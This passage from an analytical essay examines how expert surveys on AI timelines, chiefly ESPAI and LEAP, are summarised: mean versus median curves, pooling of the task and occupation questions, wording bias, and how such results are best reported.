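| 51 | 51% | 95% |
| 60 | 59% | 95% |

When two people switch groups, the mean moves by two points and the median by 90. For later years, more people are in the 95% group, so the mean rises gradually while the median stays low and then jumps.

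Adamczewski found this pattern for tasks, for occupations and for each of the four jobs in the survey. For all occupations, most respondents give very low probabilities of full automation by 2040 and 2060, and a minority with high ones pulls the mean well above the median. By 2200 the median is higher than the mean. By 2500 a majority considers full automation nearly certain, and the remaining skeptics hold the mean down. The median curve therefore always concentrates the probability in fewer years, which makes it look more confident. It looks that way because the median doesn't depend on how far the minority's answers are from the majority's, not because the experts agree more.

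People who answer "never" affect the late end of the mean most. If a share *s* of respondents give the event practically no chance at any date, and the others' average probability by year *t* is F(t), the overall mean is

(1 − s) × F(t).

If a share s of respondents are complete skeptics, who give a probability of zero at every date, the others must average 0.8 / (1 − s) for the mean to reach 80%. That is 89% if a tenth of respondents are complete skeptics, and 94% if 15% are. If a fifth are complete skeptics, the mean can't exceed 80% even when everyone else is certain. Respondents who give very late dates have nearly the same effect until those dates get close. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published occupation forecast, the 80% date is 2843.

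Grace and colleagues counted "never" as 100 million years in 2023 and report that the exact number made no difference. In 2022 they had used the latest year that any other respondent gave. Their report makes sense for an average of probabilities, because a curve that is still near zero in 2200 lowers the average equally whether it rises in 10,000 years or in 100 million. In an average of years, one "never" among 1,000 answers would add 100,000 years.

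The first part of the Forecasting Research Institute's two-part AGI question is about the chance of AGI before 2100. An expert who doubts that AGI will ever come can give a low probability there instead of inventing a distant year.

### The case for one pooled forecast

There are good reasons to report the task and occupation results separately. If the questions concern different events, a pooled curve forecasts neither event. If they concern the same event, the gap between the results is the best available evidence of how much the wording matters, and pooling hides it. Publishing both curves also lets readers combine them if they want to, whereas they couldn't recover the separate curves from a pooled one.

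In his main reply, Adamczewski argues that readers will repeat one number whatever the survey team does, so publishing two mostly lets them choose the one they like. To check this, he looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Seven reported at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the task result, and one gave both.

Six articles is a small sample, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If a coin toss had decided which question each article used, all six would have used the task question only one time in 64. Three of the six have "catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in their titles, and an early date makes those subjects more urgent. There are also more innocent reasons to use the task question, since over twice as many people answered it and its definition is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI. Whatever the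 reason, the selection matters because the survey gets so much attention. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

The table compares Adamczewski's pooled forecast with the two separate ones. The last row is a rough estimate of what he would have got with the ordinary average, using straight lines between published points.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
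|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| Both pooled, mean (estimate) | about 2037 | about 2080 | after 2110 |

Adamczewski's table gives 2110 as the 50% date for occupations, although his text repeats the published 2116. He doesn't explain the difference, but it may be partly because he wrote new code for the whole analysis. The difference is small compared with the gap between the questions.

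The pooled 80% date, 2103, is earlier than the 80% dates for both tasks and occupations, which no weighted average of the two published curves could produce. It is that early because he switched to medians, which limits the skeptics' influence. He also replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones, but this made little difference. The switch to medians, rather than pooling, therefore explains why experts look much less doubtful with a date of 2103 than with 2843.

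AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the new analysis, and the project plans to use the code for later rounds. But people can also use a pooled number to support an argument. In early 2025, an EA Forum post presented the result under the title *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* and offered to bet $10,000 that superintelligent AI won't arrive by the end of 2028. That title is fair to readers who had seen only the 2047 figure, but someone who had seen only the 2116 figure could have written that experts' timelines are shorter than you have been told.

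A commenter on the post noticed that at least a quarter of the respondents seem to be 100% sure of automation by 2103, and doubted that they were experts. Some of them may well be overconfident. But the organizers didn't ask anyone for a probability in 2103, so many of these figures come from the fitted curves. If someone gives a 90% chance within 50 years, their fitted curve can easily be near 100% at 80 years.

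Adamczewski also criticizes the separate approach for separating the questions but not the answer formats. ESPAI's curves pool the two formats, even though the format alone moved the task date by 17 years. Someone who objects to pooling different wordings should want four curves, one for each question in each format. Grace and colleagues do give separate 50% dates for HLMI, but every chart combines the formats.

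This is a fair criticism of the presentation, but it doesn't show that pooling answers about tasks and occupations is as safe as pooling the two formats. People in both format groups read the same definition of HLMI, so they were forecasting the same event, but it is disputed whether the questions about tasks and occupations describe the same event.

Anyone who accepts the argument about the surgeon has another reason to pool, which Adamczewski doesn't mention. On that argument, full automation of labor must be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. The averages for 2043 break this rule, with 35% for HLMI and 12% for full automation. We can look for the pair of probabilities *h* and *f* that obeys the rule, so that *f* is at least as large as *h*, and stays as close as possible to what people said. That means making

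(h − 35)² + (f − 12)²

as small as possible. The solution is to set both to 23.5%, the simple average. Pooling with equal weights is therefore the smallest correction that makes the two forecasts consistent. The smallest correction need not be the right one, though. If the occupation group misread its question and the task group didn't, only the 12% should move.

### What equal weights assume

Adamczewski gave the occupation and task answers equal weight by resampling (drawing repeatedly from) the occupation answers, which were the smaller set. The choice of weights has a large effect. These estimates again use the ordinary average and straight lines between the published points.

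| Weight on the task question | Pooled 50% date |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2047 |
| 69%, its share of the answers | about 2068 |
| 50% | about 2080 |
| 0% | 2110 |

Weighting by the number of answers would be hard to defend, because the forecast would then depend on how many people the organizers chose to ask each question. Equal weights look more neutral, but they treat the two wordings as a fair sample of all the ways to ask. The team wrote these wordings for the 2016 survey and has kept them since, rather than drawing them at random.

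Suppose the team had written a third question, such as one that lists hard tasks and then asks about every task, and given it a third of the weight. The pooled date would be about 2069 if people had answered it like the task question, and about 2090 if they had answered it like the occupation question. Either way, the team's 2016 decision about which questions to write shifts the date by around a decade.

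Even a fair sample of two would be very small. When a survey uses *k* wordings, the error that remains in the average from wording has a variance of

σ_b² / k,

where σ_b is the standard deviation of the bias across possible wordings. With two wordings that give 2047 and 2116, our best estimate of the resulting standard error is half the gap, or 34.5 years. The textbook 95% interval for the mean of two observations extends 12.7 standard errors to each side, which is more than 400 years. Nobody should take an interval like that literally, but it gives an idea of how little two wordings can reveal about all the others. The calculation also assumes that the biases average out to zero. If most wordings lead experts to dates that are too late, as the recent results in mathematics might suggest, adding more of them won't help.

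Pooling also assumes that there is only one event. If there are two, each question has its own true date, and the difference between the groups' average answers is, apart from noise,

(T₂ − T₁) + (b₂ − b₁).

The survey measures only the total. If the first explanation of the gap is right, the first bracket is zero and all 69 years are bias. If the second is right, the years are mostly a real delay between the events, and pooling the dates is like averaging a train's departure and arrival times. The earlier evidence suggests that the gap includes both bias and delay. In that case, no choice of weights would make the pooled date a clean forecast of anything, though it may still be a reasonable number for someone who can't decide between the explanations.

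Asking about the delay directly would be better. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) took this approach to a similar problem in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public to forecast economic growth, employment and other measures, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

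The average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, yet most economists' overall forecasts stayed near historical trends. The conditional answers show that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they expected different rates of progress. A single growth forecast from each person couldn't have separated these two sources of disagreement.

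ESPAI could do the same by asking when machines will be able to do every task, and then how many more years it would take until they could do every occupation. Someone who answers "none" thinks the two events are the same, but pooling the dates of someone who answers "seventy" would misrepresent her view. The first answer might influence the second, but both would come from the same person.

### Questions that events can settle

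Murphy and colleagues argue that when a question is ambiguous, forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right. LEAP therefore fixes in advance how it will judge each question, and pays its panelists partly for accuracy. Each monthly survey has five or six questions, on subjects such as electricity use, test scores and AI companionship. Some concern the distant future, but others could be settled by the end of 2025. A LEAP author wrote in the comments on *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that no single question can meet every reasonable requirement and that readers should treat the survey as "a portfolio of questions."

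The main advantage of this approach is that readers can measure the group's error by subtracting *T* from the average answer once *T* is known. If panelists' answers to questions about 2027 are consistently too late, readers can allow for that in the panelists' forecasts for 2040.

That only works if the same error carries over to long-range questions, which is far from certain. A panel that underestimates progress on test scores might still be too optimistic about when machines can run a hospital. The questions that resolve soonest also tend to be narrow, while most people who look up AI timelines want answers to broad ones. Even precise criteria can be misunderstood. The LEAP team dropped a question about the use of AI in schools because so many panelists had misinterpreted it.

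Repeating a survey also helps before the outcome is known, because if a wording adds the same bias each time, the bias disappears when we subtract one round from the next. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large an impact AI will have by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Someone who distrusts the scale can still accept that opinion moved upward. Between 2022 and 2023, the task dates from ESPAI's two answer formats moved by the same amount, as they would if each format's bias stayed constant.

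LEAP also measures how much of the spread in its forecasts is disagreement. For many questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. The total variance of all their forecasts then splits into two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of the people's means.

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30%, with a standard deviation of 15. The variances of their forecasts are 25 and 225, which average 125. Their means each lie 10 points from the midpoint, which adds 100. The total variance is therefore 225, of which individual uncertainty makes up 56% and disagreement makes up the rest.

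Across all LEAP questions of this kind, 49% of the variation was individual uncertainty and 51% was disagreement between experts. For the real question about work hours, individual uncertainty made up 65% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 but 53% for 2030, so disagreement mattered more at the longer range. These shares help readers tell whether a wide combined curve comes from experts who are all unsure or from confident experts who disagree.

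Neither share includes wording bias, because all panelists answer the same version of a question. A survey would need to use several versions to measure wording bias as a third share.

Murphy and colleagues also warn that a pooled distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, since averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. For example, one forecaster might know only that half of all such events happen and always say 50%, while another always knows the outcome and says 0% or 100%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their average is 75% for events that always happen and 25% for events that never do. The average is underconfident because it gives the uninformed forecaster as much weight as the informed one. The wide curves from ESPAI could be underconfident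 for the same reason, if some respondents know much more than others.

### How much weight expert dates deserve

Grace and colleagues treat wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own forecasts. They write that if seemingly unimportant changes can move the answers this far, even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide. A forum comment titled *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?* quotes Katja Grace as saying that asking experts is one of several ways to estimate AI timelines and that "we should weight that one down a lot." The commenter complained that the survey paper made the opposite case by listing reasons to trust experts' foresight.

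The 2025 journal report is more balanced. It says that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses but have no special training in forecasting. It recommends combining their answers with trends in AI progress, comparisons with similar past events, economic models and forecasts from other groups.

AI Impacts also defends the survey's methods as more robust than critics assume. This is consistent with the questions being biased. Good sampling, payments and reminders help show what researchers would say to a given question, but they don't reduce the bias in the question itself.

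Allowing for wording can greatly reduce the weight an expert survey gets when combined with other evidence. A common rule for combining two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance. Suppose a reader has another estimate of the date, based on trends in AI progress, with a standard deviation of 15 years. If she counts only the survey's sampling error, perhaps 3 years, the survey gets 96% of the weight. If she also allows for wording, and uses the 34.5 years from before, it gets 16%. The 15-year figure is invented, and estimates based on trends have biases of their own.

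Expert surveys still deserve some weight even though their answers depend on wording. David Mathers, a LEAP panelist who had misread one of its questions, conceded that even well-designed expert surveys are weaker evidence than he had thought. But he saw no better way to find out what experts think, and suggested that surveys test more versions of their questions. The LEAP author also warned against assuming that a noisy measurement contains no signal. ESPAI's 2023 answers, for example, show that few researchers thought HLMI was certain within ten years and few thought it was impossible, whichever question format they were given.

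### What to report from such a survey

Adamczewski would never reduce the results to a single median year. In place of ESPAI's narrow confidence band, he shades the middle half of individual forecasts. He first tried the middle 95%, but it covered almost the entire chart. For automation by 2048, the middle half ranges from a 1% chance to 60%, and for 2103 from 25% to 100%. For a short summary, he suggests saying that experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating "all tasks or occupations" will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103.

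Giving two dates with their probabilities is a clear improvement, and so is showing the disagreement. The phrase "all tasks or occupations" is less helpful, because it conceals that the answer depends on which of the two the survey asked about. A careful reader should keep them apart, state the definitions and say how much the format matters. For the 2023 survey, that takes four sentences:

AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 gave machines a 10% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Others, asked about every occupation instead, gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. For tasks, the 50% date was 2040 among people asked for a year and 2057 among those asked for a probability. Individuals' typical answers for the chance of machines being able to do every task within 20 years ranged from 4% to 75%.

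Anyone who reports a pooled date should also state how much weight each question got and whether the date comes from a mean or a median, since each of these choices can move it by years or decades. A headline is too short for these details, but it can give two dates. For the 2023 round, it could say that AI researchers expect full automation to become possible by 2047 when asked about tasks and by 2116 when asked about jobs.
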